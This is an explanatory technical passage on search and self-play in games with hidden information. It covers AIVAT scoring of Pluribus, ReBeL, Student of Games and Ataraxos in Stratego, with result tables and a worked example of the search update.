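In an invented example, one shared card is still to come, and a quarter of the remaining cards would give Pluribus the better hand. The estimated result for Pluribus is +1,500 dollars for those cards and −500 dollars for the others, so the average is 0.25 × 1,500 − 0.75 × 500 = 0. To remove most of the card's effect on the score, AIVAT subtracts the estimate for the card that arrives from the actual result and adds the average. If a good card arrives and Pluribus wins 1,800 dollars, AIVAT records 1,800 − 1,500 + 0 = 300. If a bad card arrives and Pluribus loses 500 dollars, AIVAT records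 −500 + 500 + 0 = 0.

Poor estimates remove less of the luck but do not bias the result, because the amounts subtracted and added back cancel out over many hands regardless of the estimates. Because Pluribus computes a strategy for every hand it could hold, AIVAT can also estimate what each of those hands would have earned in the same situation, instead of relying on the one Pluribus was dealt.

For the second match, Brown and Sandholm also replayed each hand with a sixth copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted its result from the human's. The sixth copy must break even on average against five copies of itself, so this correction removes luck without favouring either side.

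AIVAT typically cuts the variance of poker results by a factor of about nine, and so the standard error by a factor of three. Without it, the first match would have had a standard error of roughly 75 mbb/game, and a win of 48 mbb/game would not have been statistically significant. The match would have needed about 90,000 hands, or 500 hours of play, to reach the precision of the adjusted score.

### What samples of this size support

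The evidence that Pluribus was profitable is good but not overwhelming. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which tests only for a win. A two-sided 95 percent interval for Pluribus's win rate runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/game in the first match, which just includes zero, and from about 3 to 62 in the second. Combining the two matches' p-values by a standard method gives about 0.002. But the size of the advantage remains very uncertain, and the difference between the average win rates of 48 and 33 mbb/game is not good evidence of a difference between the two formats.

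The first match also doesn't show that Pluribus was better than every player in it. If Pluribus wins 48 mbb/game, the other five seats lose an average of about 10 each, but some of them can still win more than Pluribus. The participant who played the most hands (9,121) finished 142 mbb/game ahead. AIVAT can't reduce the variance in individual humans' results by much, because nobody knows the probabilities with which they choose their actions. Even after a simpler correction, that player's standard error was 86 mbb/game. Brown and Sandholm rightly draw no conclusions about individuals.

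"Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker" suggests that the professionals found no weakness to exploit, because Pluribus's results were fairly steady over the 12 days. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the difference between the first and second halves of the match has a standard error of about 50 mbb/game. The professionals could have found a weakness late in the match and erased Pluribus's whole advantage without this showing clearly in the results.

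Neither match included a version of Pluribus without search, a test Brown and Sandholm thought too expensive. At the first match's rates, halving its standard error would have taken 40,000 hands and $200,000, and testing the version without search would have meant paying for a second match.

Pluribus's developers estimated that stopping the search early reduced the computing resources it needed at least 100,000-fold. That estimate compares two ways of searching, so it doesn't measure how many more chips Pluribus won by searching.

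Pluribus used "donk betting" far more often than professionals do. This means ending one betting round with a call and then opening the next with a bet, which conventional wisdom treats as a mistake. Search was directly involved in these bets because they always come after the first round, where Pluribus searches before it acts, though the blueprint might have favoured them too.

### Modicum with and without search

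Matches between programs need no paid players, so researchers can afford to repeat them with parts of a program removed. Brown and colleagues did this in 2018 with Modicum, the two-player program in which they first used continuation strategies. Modicum played Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, the 2016 and 2018 winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Both opponents looked up every action in a table computed in advance. Baby Tartanian8's table had taken about 2 million core-hours to compute and Slumbot's 250,000, compared with 700 for Modicum's blueprint. Modicum played on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, about what a laptop has.

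The table gives Modicum's results with 95 percent confidence intervals. In the middle row, the search assumed that both players would follow the blueprint after every leaf node. In the last row, it let the opponent choose among several continuation strategies.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/game) | Against Slumbot (mbb/game) |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
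| Search with one value per leaf | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with continuation strategies | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Search turned losses to Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot into wins. Against Baby Tartanian8 it added 63 mbb/game, 47 from search alone and 16 from adding the continuation strategies. Against Slumbot it added 22 mbb/game, but the margins of error are too wide to divide that gain between the two steps.

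Modicum mostly avoided bets that its opponents' tables were likely to lack, so little of this gain can have come from confusing those opponents. However, Brown and colleagues built the blueprint to supply leaf values, not to play by itself, and a program designed to play without search would have had a better blueprint.

Against Baby Tartanian8, search added about 70 mbb/game to Libratus's blueprint, which had taken far more computation to produce. That blueprint did 49 mbb/game better than Modicum's without search, and the full Libratus did 57 better than the full Modicum. Search added a similar amount to both programs, so it did not make up for Modicum's weaker blueprint in these matches. However, the two programs searched in different ways, and Libratus used far more hardware for its search.

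Modicum's performance also depended on how it estimated values at the leaves of its search. When Brown and colleagues replaced its simulated continuations in the second betting round with estimates from their small neural network, it lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10 mbb/game instead of winning by 6.

### Exploitability and the number of continuation strategies

In a separate experiment, Brown and colleagues measured how many continuation strategies a search needs, using the two-round version of no-limit hold'em. One player opened with a bet of 0.75 times the pot, but the other player's abstraction contained only bets of half the pot and the whole pot. The second player therefore searched to the end of the first round for a reply. Brown and colleagues varied how many strategies for the rest of the game the opponent could choose from at the leaves.

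With only one strategy at the leaves, the search was more exploitable than rounding the bet to a size in the abstraction. With more strategies, it became much less exploitable than rounding. With 16, it did almost as well as if the abstraction had included the 0.75 bet from the start, which was the best that could be expected. A search to the end of the game would have done slightly better, but its subgame would have been about 10,000 times larger.

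The one-value search looks poor in the exploitability test, but in matches against Baby Tartanian8 it improved Modicum's result by 47 mbb/game. Baby Tartanian8 played from a fixed table and did not look for weaknesses. An opponent who did might have found many, so the exploitability test is more relevant for a program that will face professionals over several days.

### Brown's factor of 100,000

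Noam Brown gave a much higher estimate of the value of search in Stanford's *Strategic Games*, a lecture on his work in poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy. As a doctoral student, he had plotted exploitability against the number of buckets in a blueprint. Multiplying the buckets by 100 roughly halved exploitability, while adding search cut it about sevenfold. By extending the line for blueprints without search, he estimated that they would need about 100,000 times as many buckets to match those with search. He had made his models about 100 times larger in the first three or four years of his doctorate, but because of this result he spent the next year on search instead.

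Brown also explained why poker researchers had given search so little attention. Many came from game theory rather than from chess or Go, search made experiments slow and computationally demanding, and the annual competition limited computation during play. Above all, people expected perhaps only a tenfold gain from search.

In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) attributes the plot to the 2017 experiments on safe and unsafe search. Of the games Brown and Sandholm tested in those experiments, the three-round version of hold'em fits his description best. The "with search" row below uses reach solving with uncertain estimates.

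| Exploitability (mbb/game) | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 684.6 | 465.1 | 345.5 |
| With search | 116.8 | 85.8 | 72.6 |

A hundredfold increase in buckets does halve the blueprint's exploitability here. Search reduces it by a factor of 4.8 to 5.9, a little less than seven. If that trend continued, the blueprint would need about 37,000 to 150,000 times as many buckets to match search, depending on the starting point, so Brown's figure is a reasonable extrapolation.

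But the trend cannot continue that far in this game. The last betting round has only about 55 million different card situations for each sequence of bets. A blueprint with that many buckets would group no hands together and could have an exploitability close to zero. It would have about 2,760 times as many buckets as the 20,000-bucket blueprint, so the true multiplier for the 20,000-bucket blueprint must be smaller than that. A factor of 100,000 is possible only for the crudest blueprint, which has 200 buckets.

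The figure is much lower for the two-round game, where a blueprint with 30,000 buckets and no search was less exploitable than one with 200 buckets and search. In that game, 150 times as many buckets were enough to replace search. A very large multiplier is plausible for full-sized no-limit hold'em because it has far more situations to distinguish, but nobody has measured one.

In the same lecture, Brown also estimated a factor of 100,000 for AlphaGo Zero. He used a rule of thumb that doubling a network's size and training adds about 120 Elo points, which is close to the rate in the Hex study. Closing a gap of about 2,000 points would then take about 17 doublings, or a factor of roughly 100,000. This estimate also assumes that the rate holds far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it.

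### The same argument for language models

Brown argued in the lecture that language models were like the old poker programs, in that developers spent millions of dollars on training but used very little computation for each answer. He later helped to develop OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. According to his 2026 slides, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and a model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, while systems built from repeated model calls now run for days or weeks. As in poker, extra computation at the time of use has kept producing better results. But weak language models gain little from it, whereas in the three-round poker game, search reduced exploitability by the largest factor for the crudest blueprint. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*,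 a 2025 interview, Brown said that extended reasoning would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, and The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, from 2026, includes the similar point that a thousand linked queries to GPT-3 would hardly have beaten one. Reasoning also cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, such as someone's date of birth. The gain depends on the method as well. Taking the most common of many answers raised one model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 33.6 to 50.3 percent, but according to Brown's slides, this stops helping before 100 samples. A single long chain of reasoning can go further but takes longer, and Brown expects both the cost and the waiting time to limit how far developers can extend it.

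## ReBeL and Student of Games: training by search in games with hidden information

Pluribus built its blueprint through self-play without search, and the searches it ran during play never improved that blueprint. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, used the results of its searches to train the network that guided later searches. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, brought this loop to games with hidden information in a program called ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning). They note that Pluribus's approach needs self-play to produce a strong blueprint without search, which is possible in poker but may not be in other games.

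### Why the loop from Go fails with hidden cards

AlphaGo Zero's network returns one value for each position, which is not enough when the value also depends on the players' strategies. In the two-card game, Bob sees the same bet whether Alice bets with every card or bluffs with only a third of her Queens, but his average result is zero in the first case and a loss of one dollar in the second.

The network needs the belief distributions about both players' hands, which together with the public state form a *public belief state*. Showing it a player's private card instead does not solve the problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that such a network evaluates a situation to which the opponent cannot respond, because the opponent does not know the card. In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has exactly one value under good play, so a network can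 learn it.

DeepStack's value networks already took beliefs as input, but they were trained on randomly generated situations. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning to evaluate Go positions by placing stones at random. This worked for DeepStack because its designers used their knowledge of poker to generate realistic situations and to group similar hands.

### A game with a referee

To show how beliefs can replace hidden cards, Brown and colleagues describe a game in which each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. They then change the rules so that only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each action for each possible card, which takes 156 numbers. The referee then picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card. Both players hear the announcement, so they can use Bayes' rule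 to update their beliefs about both cards.

The second game has no hidden information. Its state consists of the actions so far and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. It is strategically identical to the first as long as the players know each other's strategies, as they do in self-play because the program controls both sides.

AlphaGo Zero's method could now in principle be applied directly, but a tree search cannot try the moves one by one because each move consists of 156 numbers that can vary continuously. ReBeL instead uses CFR, which adjusts the probabilities for each card a little at a time. This works in two-player zero-sum games because the optimisation problem is convex, so gradual improvements cannot get stuck at a strategy that is better than similar strategies but not the best overall.

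### One hand of ReBeL's training

ReBeL starts each training hand from the public belief state at the deal and repeats four steps:

1. It builds a subgame from the current public belief state. In poker, this extends to the end of the betting round.
2. It runs CFR on the subgame and, like DeepStack, keeps updating the leaf values with its value network.
3. It averages the values that CFR computed for each hand at the root, and adds them to the network's training data.
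4. It picks one of the CFR iterations at random, follows that iteration's strategies to a leaf node, and makes the public belief state there the root of the next subgame.

The loop repeats until the hand ends. In the fourth step, one player acts at random a quarter of the time, so that the network also learns about situations that good players would avoid. The iteration is chosen at random for a similar reason, since the network has to be accurate for the beliefs that arise throughout a CFR run, not just at its end.

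Accurate values spread backwards through the game. In the last betting round, the subgame reaches the end of the hand, so CFR works with real payoffs. The network learns the resulting values and can then supply good leaf values for searches one round earlier. A second, optional network learns the strategies that the searches produce and gives later searches a better starting point. In a game without hidden information, the procedure is similar to AlphaZero's but uses a different search.

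For poker, ReBeL's value network has 2,660 inputs. All but eight of them are beliefs, 1,326 for each player. The network returns a value for every hand one player could hold. ReBeL does not group hands into buckets, and it uses one network for the whole game, whereas DeepStack needed several. It still relies on some human knowledge of poker, because its designers chose the bet sizes and limited each decision to at most nine actions.

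### Why ReBeL acts on a random iteration

During training, ReBeL has access to both players' strategies, so it can calculate the beliefs exactly. A real opponent's strategy is unknown, and assuming one is dangerous, as in Coin Toss.

Suppose ReBeL plays Bob in the two-card game, and its search finds that Alice should bluff with almost exactly a third of her Queens. Bob's best reply is to call every time if the computed figure is slightly above a third, and to fold every time if it is slightly below. Alice can exploit either reply. She averages 33 cents at equilibrium, but she can average 50 cents by never bluffing if Bob always calls, and a dollar by betting every card if he always folds.

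This happens because, in the game with the referee, a player who announces a strategy cannot change it after hearing the reply, as Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. The second player can therefore reply carelessly without losing anything, so an equilibrium of the game with the referee may be a very poor strategy in the original game. They prove that it can even be maximally exploitable.

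ReBeL avoids this by choosing a CFR iteration at random during real play too, and assuming that both players follow the strategies from that iteration. Both players' strategies keep swinging during the search, but their averages approach the equilibrium, in which Bob calls two times in three. If Bob picks an iteration at random, he therefore calls about that often. Even if Alice knows exactly how the program works, she cannot know which iteration it picked.

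Brown and colleagues prove that with an accurate value network and enough iterations, a program using this method plays close to a Nash equilibrium on average. It does not need the limits on the opponent's winnings that re-solving uses. ReBeL uses Linear CFR, so it rarely picks one of the poor early iterations.

The poker program does not fully meet the conditions of the proof. It evaluates leaf nodes with beliefs based on the average strategy so far, using a shortcut that nobody had proved sound. A version trained with the proven method lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 mbb/game, while the version with the shortcut won by 9.

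Sokota and colleagues instead propose adding a small reward for randomness to the players' payoffs. Each subgame then has only one equilibrium, so careless replies are no longer among the solutions. Making the reward small enough brings the result as close as desired to an equilibrium of the original game.

### ReBeL in poker and Liar's Dice

The table compares ReBeL's results in heads-up no-limit hold'em with those of two earlier programs, in mbb/game. The margins are one standard error.

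| Opponent | ReBeL | Modicum | Libratus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slumbot | 45 ± 5 | 11 ± 5 | – |
| Baby Tartanian8 | 9 ± 4 | 6 ± 3 | 63 ± 14 |
| Professionals | 165 ± 69 | – | 147 ± 39 |

ReBeL's only human opponent was Dong Kim, who had lost the least of the four players in the Libratus match. They played 7,500 hands, and ReBeL never took more than five seconds over a decision. The result is good evidence that ReBeL was better than Kim, but the size of its advantage is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of about 30 to 300 mbb/game. ReBeL won far less than Libratus did against Baby Tartanian8, the only program both had played. These results show that training with search, with much less expert knowledge built in, could reach a similar standard to Libratus against people, but not that it produced a stronger poker player.

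Generating ReBeL's training data took 90 machines with eight GPUs each, mainly because every search has to evaluate its leaf nodes many times.

One experiment used a shortened form of hold'em with no betting in the first two rounds, which made it possible to calculate exploitability. ReBeL became about as hard to exploit as a strategy from 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. Leading poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations. In the same experiment, a network trained on random beliefs instead of those from self-play learned nothing useful.

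ReBeL also came close to an equilibrium in Liar's Dice, where players make increasingly high claims about all the dice but see only their own. With one six-sided die per player, its exploitability was at most 0.024. Ordinary CFR on the whole game reached 0.002 with the same number of iterations, so ReBeL's method is worthwhile only when the game is too large for tabular CFR.

### Student of Games: growing the tree while solving it

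ReBeL searches every line of play to a fixed depth. This suits poker, where a betting round is short, but it would waste most of the computation in chess or Go. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that can play both kinds of game because it searches selected lines more deeply. Several of its designers had worked on DeepStack.

Student of Games uses a search method called *growing-tree CFR*, which starts with a tree containing the current public belief state and the public states directly after it. The search alternates between running CFR on the current tree, with a network evaluating the leaf nodes, and expanding the tree. To expand it, the program samples a possible set of hidden cards or positions from the beliefs at the root and simulates play from there. It chooses each action by giving equal weight to the average CFR strategy and a selection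 formula like AlphaGo's. When the simulation reaches a public state outside the tree, the program adds that state.

In chess and Go, the program adds only the most promising new move, since one good move is enough. In games with hidden information, it adds every new move, because the best strategy may need to mix several.

This generality requires more computation. Every round of CFR passes through the whole tree, which keeps growing, so doubling the number of rounds makes the search take about four times as long. With hidden information, the program also has to re-evaluate old leaf nodes, whereas in chess or Go one evaluation per position is enough.

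During play, Student of Games keeps its strategy safe through re-solving, as DeepStack did. DeepStack could always take the values it needed from its previous search, because all actions in poker are public. In other games, the previous search may not contain the current public state, so Student of Games starts from the closest earlier state that the search did contain and works forward to the current one.

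Student of Games trains its network on complete self-play games, which supply results and the strategies found by search, and on public belief states that the network had to evaluate during searches. The program sets some of these states aside, runs a new search from each and trains the network on the values it finds. Those searches produce further examples, and the program keeps a fraction of them. The network therefore also learns about situations that the program considers but does not reach in play.

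Schmid and colleagues prove that exploitability falls as the search gets longer and the network more accurate. They could measure exploitability in Leduc hold'em and a small version of the board game Scotland Yard, where it fell with both more training and more search. They also argue that ReBeL keeps its guarantee only if it uses the same search in play as in training, whereas Student of Games can search for much longer in play than in training. In chess, Student of Games trained with 400 simulations per move and played with up to 60,000.

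### Results in four games

For chess and Go, Schmid and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaZero with similar computing resources. The larger searches in the table used 60,000 simulations per move in chess and 16,000 in Go. A rating of zero matches a weak setting of the engine Stockfish in chess and the program GnuGo in Go.

| Program | Chess (Elo) | Go (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, larger search | 592 | 3139 |
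| Student of Games, larger search | 420 | 1970 |
| AlphaZero, 8,000 simulations | 455 | 2875 |
| Student of Games, 8,000 simulations | 268 | 1902 |

In chess, Student of Games was less than 200 points behind AlphaZero and finished ahead of Stockfish 8 with four threads and a second per move. In Go, it was about 1,000 points behind AlphaZero. It won two of 400 games against an AlphaZero that ran half as many simulations, though its designers estimate that it played at the level of a top amateur and possibly a professional. They suspect that Monte Carlo tree search is more efficient than CFR when nothing is hidden. The Go ratings fit this explanation, since doubling the search added 264 points to AlphaZero and only 68 to Student of Games, but in chess the two programs gained about equally from a longer search.

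Student of Games was also weaker than specialist programs in poker. It beat Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb/game over 3.1 million hands, compared with 45 for ReBeL and 176 ± 44 for Supremus, an improved version of DeepStack. One likely reason is that it considered only one raise size in each hand, drawn at random between half the pot and the whole pot. It beat a limited version of local best response, which could only fold or call, by 434 mbb/game.

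Student of Games had its best result against a specialist program in Scotland Yard, where detectives chase a player called Mr. X around a map of London and see him only in certain rounds. The strongest earlier program, PimBot, samples his possible locations and searches from each one. Student of Games won 55 percent of its games against PimBot, using 400 simulations per move to PimBot's 10 million. PimBot played no better with 10 million simulations than with one million, so more computation would probably not have closed the gap.

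Student of Games is a single algorithm, but its designers chose different networks for different kinds of game. *Modeling Uncertainty* (2025) argues that this limits how general the algorithm is.

### Too many hidden states to list

ReBeL and Student of Games both store a probability for every hand or arrangement a player might have. In hold'em, this means 1,326 numbers per player. In Scotland Yard, Mr. X can be at 199 places at most.

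In other games, the list quickly becomes too long to use. Stratego, a war game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). At four bytes per number, one belief distribution would fill about four billion yottabytes. The value network would also need an input and an output for each arrangement.

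The list of positions these methods need can be much larger than the set a player considers possible. In Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board, a player can often narrow the position down to about a million possibilities. But the opponent does not know which million, so a public belief state must also include positions that the opponent may think the player considers possible, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, calculate that the full set can reach 10<sup>18</sup> positions. In two-player hold'em, the set contains at most 1.6 million pairs of hands.

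Brown and colleagues called this problem ReBeL's most prominent limitation, and Schmid and colleagues suggested replacing the list with a model that generates a sample of likely states.

### What researchers kept in 2025 and 2026

The method still works well when the amount of hidden information is small enough. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) adapted Student of Games to competitive Pokémon battles, where both players move at the same time and chance can turn one pair of moves into hundreds of outcomes. Each player secretly picks four of six Pokémon, so there are 15 possible selections, and at most six once the first two Pokémon appear. Each Pokémon also has hidden statistics with about ten million possible settings. The program tracks a few likely settings for each Pokémon separately, so they do not multiply the number of possibilities it must list. It also assumes that the opponent knows the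 program's hidden choices, which makes it cautious but leaves only the opponent's secrets to track.

The program won 59 percent of 150 best-of-three matches against people on a public website, where its rating settled slightly above its opponents' average. Search was essential. Without it, Yu's policy networks lost 71 percent of their games to a simple program that looked one turn ahead and compared the material on each side. The main run used about 250 GPU-hours to generate games, far less computation than ReBeL or Student of Games used.

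Yu also tested whether the search needs to compute an equilibrium. When Yu replaced CFR with a form of tree search that does not look for one, neither version clearly beat the other in direct games. But an opponent that knew the program's strategy and the hidden information won 84 percent of its games against the tree search version and only 50 percent against the CFR version. As in the earlier tests of Modicum, ordinary matches did not reveal a weakness that a well-informed opponent could exploit.

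When games have more hidden information, programs have to work from samples of the possible hidden states. *MAPLE* (2026) combines AlphaZero-style search with a network that learns which hidden states best fit what a player has seen, so the search can concentrate on those. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) applies sampling to Legends of Code and Magic, a card game with about 2<sup>101</sup> possible hidden states at the start of a battle. Its program draws up to 384 possible versions of the opponent's cards, estimates how each plan would turn out against them, and picks the plan with the best average.

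This method is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, because it treats each sample as if the cards were visible. It still won 51.35 percent of 10,000 games against the reigning champion program, which does not search, with a 95 percent interval of 50.4 to 52.3. Without search, the same network won 26.8 percent. Networks trained to beat the champion won 90 percent of their games against it, but only 62 and 69 percent against two versions of the program with search. Those versions knew the opponent's deck, however, and all the tests left out the stage in which players choose their cards. Rubin found that the game suits sampling, because players reveal their cards quickly and the same side tends to win whichever hidden cards the program assumes.

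## Ataraxos: search in Stratego, where hidden arrangements cannot be listed

Stratego has far too many hidden arrangements for the belief tables that ReBeL and Student of Games use, so Ataraxos searches from a sample of arrangements, as Rubin's card-game program does. Rubin's program plays the plan with the best average over its samples, whereas Ataraxos uses the averages only to adjust the probabilities its network gave the moves, then draws a move from the adjusted probabilities. Sokota and colleagues first described the program in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in September 2026. Gabriele Farina, the paper's senior author, says in Zewe (2026), *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, that the techniques developed for poker "definitely could not scale" to this game.

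### Stratego and DeepNash

In Stratego, each player sets up 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a ten-by-ten board. The players then take turns moving one piece, usually by a single square. Only the owner can see a piece's rank until it meets an enemy piece in battle, when both players reveal their pieces. The lower-ranked piece usually leaves the board, or both do if the ranks are equal. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag or leaving the opponent without a legal move.

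DeepMind's 2022 program DeepNash learned Stratego through self-play and used almost no search during play, because searching with so much hidden information seemed too difficult. According to DeepMind (2022), DeepNash won more than 97 percent of its games against the best earlier programs and 84 percent against expert players on the website Gravon.

Sokota and colleagues argue that the Gravon result is weak evidence of how well DeepNash plays against top players. Most of the site's players had left by then, and DeepNash's opponents did not know that they faced a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses in it. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

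### Self-play with shrinking steps

Ataraxos has one network for arranging its pieces and another for moving them. The setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time. The move network gives a probability to every legal move and estimates the chances of a win, a loss and a draw. Both networks learned from the same self-play games and used no human games.

Simple self-play tends to cycle between strategies when information is hidden. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, if one player favours Rock, the other learns to favour Paper, the first then switches to Scissors, and neither settles on a strategy. CFR avoids this by averaging its strategies, but averaging is awkward with neural networks, so Sokota and colleagues damped these shifts in strategy to make the latest policy good enough to use without averaging.

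Training penalizes the move network for differing from a fixed reference policy, the *magnet*, which picks a movable piece at random and then one of its moves at random. Other limits keep each new version close to the one that played the latest games. Over about 42,000 training rounds, the team reduced the weight of the magnet penalty from 0.05 to 0.002 and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, from 0.0001 to 0.000005.

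The penalty and the update size have to decrease together. A strong penalty makes large updates safe early on, when there is most to learn, but it would leave the final policy too random. When the team weakened the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast, but then its probabilities collapsed onto a few choices. After that it learned little and was often easy to exploit.

Apart from the damping, this is ordinary policy gradient training, in which moves become more probable after good results, as in AlphaGo's self-play. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) compared generic methods of this kind with more specialised ones, including methods based on CFR. In more than 7,000 training runs, the specialised methods did no better. Four of these researchers also worked on Ataraxos.

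Self-play took a week on 16 H100 GPUs and produced 163 million games, which lasted nearly 1,300 moves on average. Ataraxos's entire training cost less than $8,000. DeepNash's training took 5.5 billion games and cost between $3 million and $4.5 million by Sokota and colleagues' estimate, which relies partly on a DeepNash developer's memory. Ataraxos saved time with a simulator that runs on GPUs and plays millions of moves per second. It also trained its move network on at most a quarter of the moves, those whose consequences differed most from the network's predictions.

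### A network that predicts the hidden pieces

After self-play, the team trained a third network on games that the finished program played against itself. This *belief network* receives what one player can see, including how the pieces have moved, and predicts the types of the opponent's hidden pieces. The simulator stores the type of every piece, so it can supply the correct answers during training.

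The network predicts the type of one piece at a time, given its earlier predictions. If it has already labeled one piece the Marshal, it should not label another the Marshal, because each side has only one. The program draws each type from the network's probabilities until the arrangement is complete, so likely arrangements come up more often than unlikely ones.

These beliefs assume that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, but people play differently. To help the network handle unfamiliar positions, the team used dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

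### One move of search

Setups come directly from the setup network. For every later move, Ataraxos runs a search with four steps:

1. The belief network draws possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces. Their number is about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves, so 25 legal moves would give 40 arrangements.
2. The program tries every legal move with every arrangement. After that first move, the move network chooses the next 39 for both sides. This makes about 1,000 rollouts of 40 moves.
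3. The move network estimates the value of each position reached, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The program averages these values for each legal move.
4. The program updates its policy for the current decision and draws a move from the result.

On one H100, this takes about 1.26 seconds.

Ataraxos considers only the pieces it actually has, whereas Pluribus had to compute a strategy for every hand it might hold. In the Battleships example, a search restricted to the true position failed because the simulated opponent knew that position and could exploit it. Ataraxos avoids this problem because its move network chooses the opponent's moves using only what the opponent would see.

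However, the simulated opponent never reacts when Ataraxos changes its policy. A search with fixed leaf values has the same flaw in Rock-Paper-Scissors, where it may return "always play Rock". Ataraxos therefore cannot simply choose the move with the best average result.

### The update, worked for three moves

Let $\hat{q}$ be the average values from the rollouts, $\pi_\theta$ the move network's probabilities and $\rho$ the magnet's. The search chooses the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

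$$\langle \hat{q}, \pi \rangle - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_\theta)$$

The first term is the expected value of a move drawn from $\pi$. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The solution for each move $a$ is

$$\pi(a) \propto \left[e^{\hat{q}(a)}\,\rho(a)^{\alpha}\,\pi_\theta(a)^{\beta}\right]^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

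Ataraxos uses $\alpha = 0.002$ and $\beta = 0.02$.

This is one step of *magnetic mirror descent*. Mirror descent improves a policy while penalising distance from the current one, and the magnet adds a second penalty. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the magnet has the same effect as adding its penalty to the game's payoffs and taking slightly smaller steps. For Ataraxos, the step size falls from $1/\beta = 50$ to $1/(\alpha+\beta)$, or about 45.5.

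Suppose there are three legal moves, each by a different piece, so the magnet gives each a probability of 1/3. The magnet's factor is the same for all three moves and cancels out, leaving weights proportional to $\pi_\theta^{0.909}\,e^{45.5\hat{q}}$. The probabilities and values below are invented.

| Move | Network's probability | Average value | Relative weight | New probability | New probability if $\beta = 0$ |
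|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.629 | 0.283 | almost 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.831 | 0.374 | 0.00005 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.759 | 0.342 | 0.99995 |

Move C has the best average, but B becomes the most likely choice because the network had given it three times the probability of C. The values correspond to scoring 55, 56 and 57 percent, counting a draw as half a win. A difference of one percentage point changes the odds between two moves by a factor of about 2.5, and a difference of five points changes them by a factor of 94. Clear mistakes are left with almost no probability, while moves of similar value still have a reasonable chance of being played. If all three values had been equal, the magnet would have moved the probabilities only slightly, to about 0.58, 0.31 and 0.11.

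The last column shows the result without the penalty for leaving the network's policy. The program would then play C almost every time because C leads B by one point, a difference that might be noise. When Sokota and colleagues removed this penalty from Ataraxos, its rating fell to 1733, below the 2095 of the move network without any search. They explain that the search then learns to exploit quirks of its own move network that other opponents do not share.

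### Search as one more training step

The search reuses the two penalties from self-play. The magnet has the same weight as at the end of training, but the penalty for leaving the current policy has a fifth of its training weight, which allows a larger step. Sokota and colleagues consider the larger step safe here because it changes one decision without affecting the network's play elsewhere, and because the rollouts give more accurate values for a single position than training does.

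Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) developed the theory behind this approach in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*. They call a search and a learning algorithm *update-equivalent* if, from any starting policy, the search chooses actions with the same probabilities as the learning algorithm would after one more iteration. Whether the search helps then depends on whether one more iteration would improve the policy. In 1996, Gerald Tesauro and G. Galperin had similarly described choosing the move with the best rollout average as a single step of policy iteration, a standard learning method.

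A program that searches at every move in effect changes its policy in all situations at once, although it computes the change only where needed. Its rollouts use the old policy for every player, including the program itself later in the game. This stays roughly accurate if the changes are small. In an experiment with the cooperative card game Hanabi, larger changes helped at first, but beyond a certain size the benefit shrank, and search could even make play worse.

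For fully cooperative games, the 2023 paper proves that if the starting policy gives every action a positive probability, a small enough step of mirror descent never lowers the expected score, and raises it unless the policy is already a local optimum. With enough rollouts, the search approximates that step as closely as desired.

There is no such proof for adversarial games like Stratego, only experiments in which magnetic mirror descent reliably approached an equilibrium. The search also lacks the limits on an opponent's winnings that make re-solving safe.

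In 2023, Sokota and colleagues tested the adversarial version in small forms of Hex and tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. They estimated exploitability by training an opponent to beat each program. On a scale from 0 to 100, adding search to random play reduced the estimate from 74 to 50 in Hex and from 78 to 50 in tic-tac-toe. A program trained with magnetic mirror descent for a million steps, without search, had estimates of 34 and 37, so a fairly short training run reduced exploitability more than adding search to random play did.

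### How much search added in Stratego

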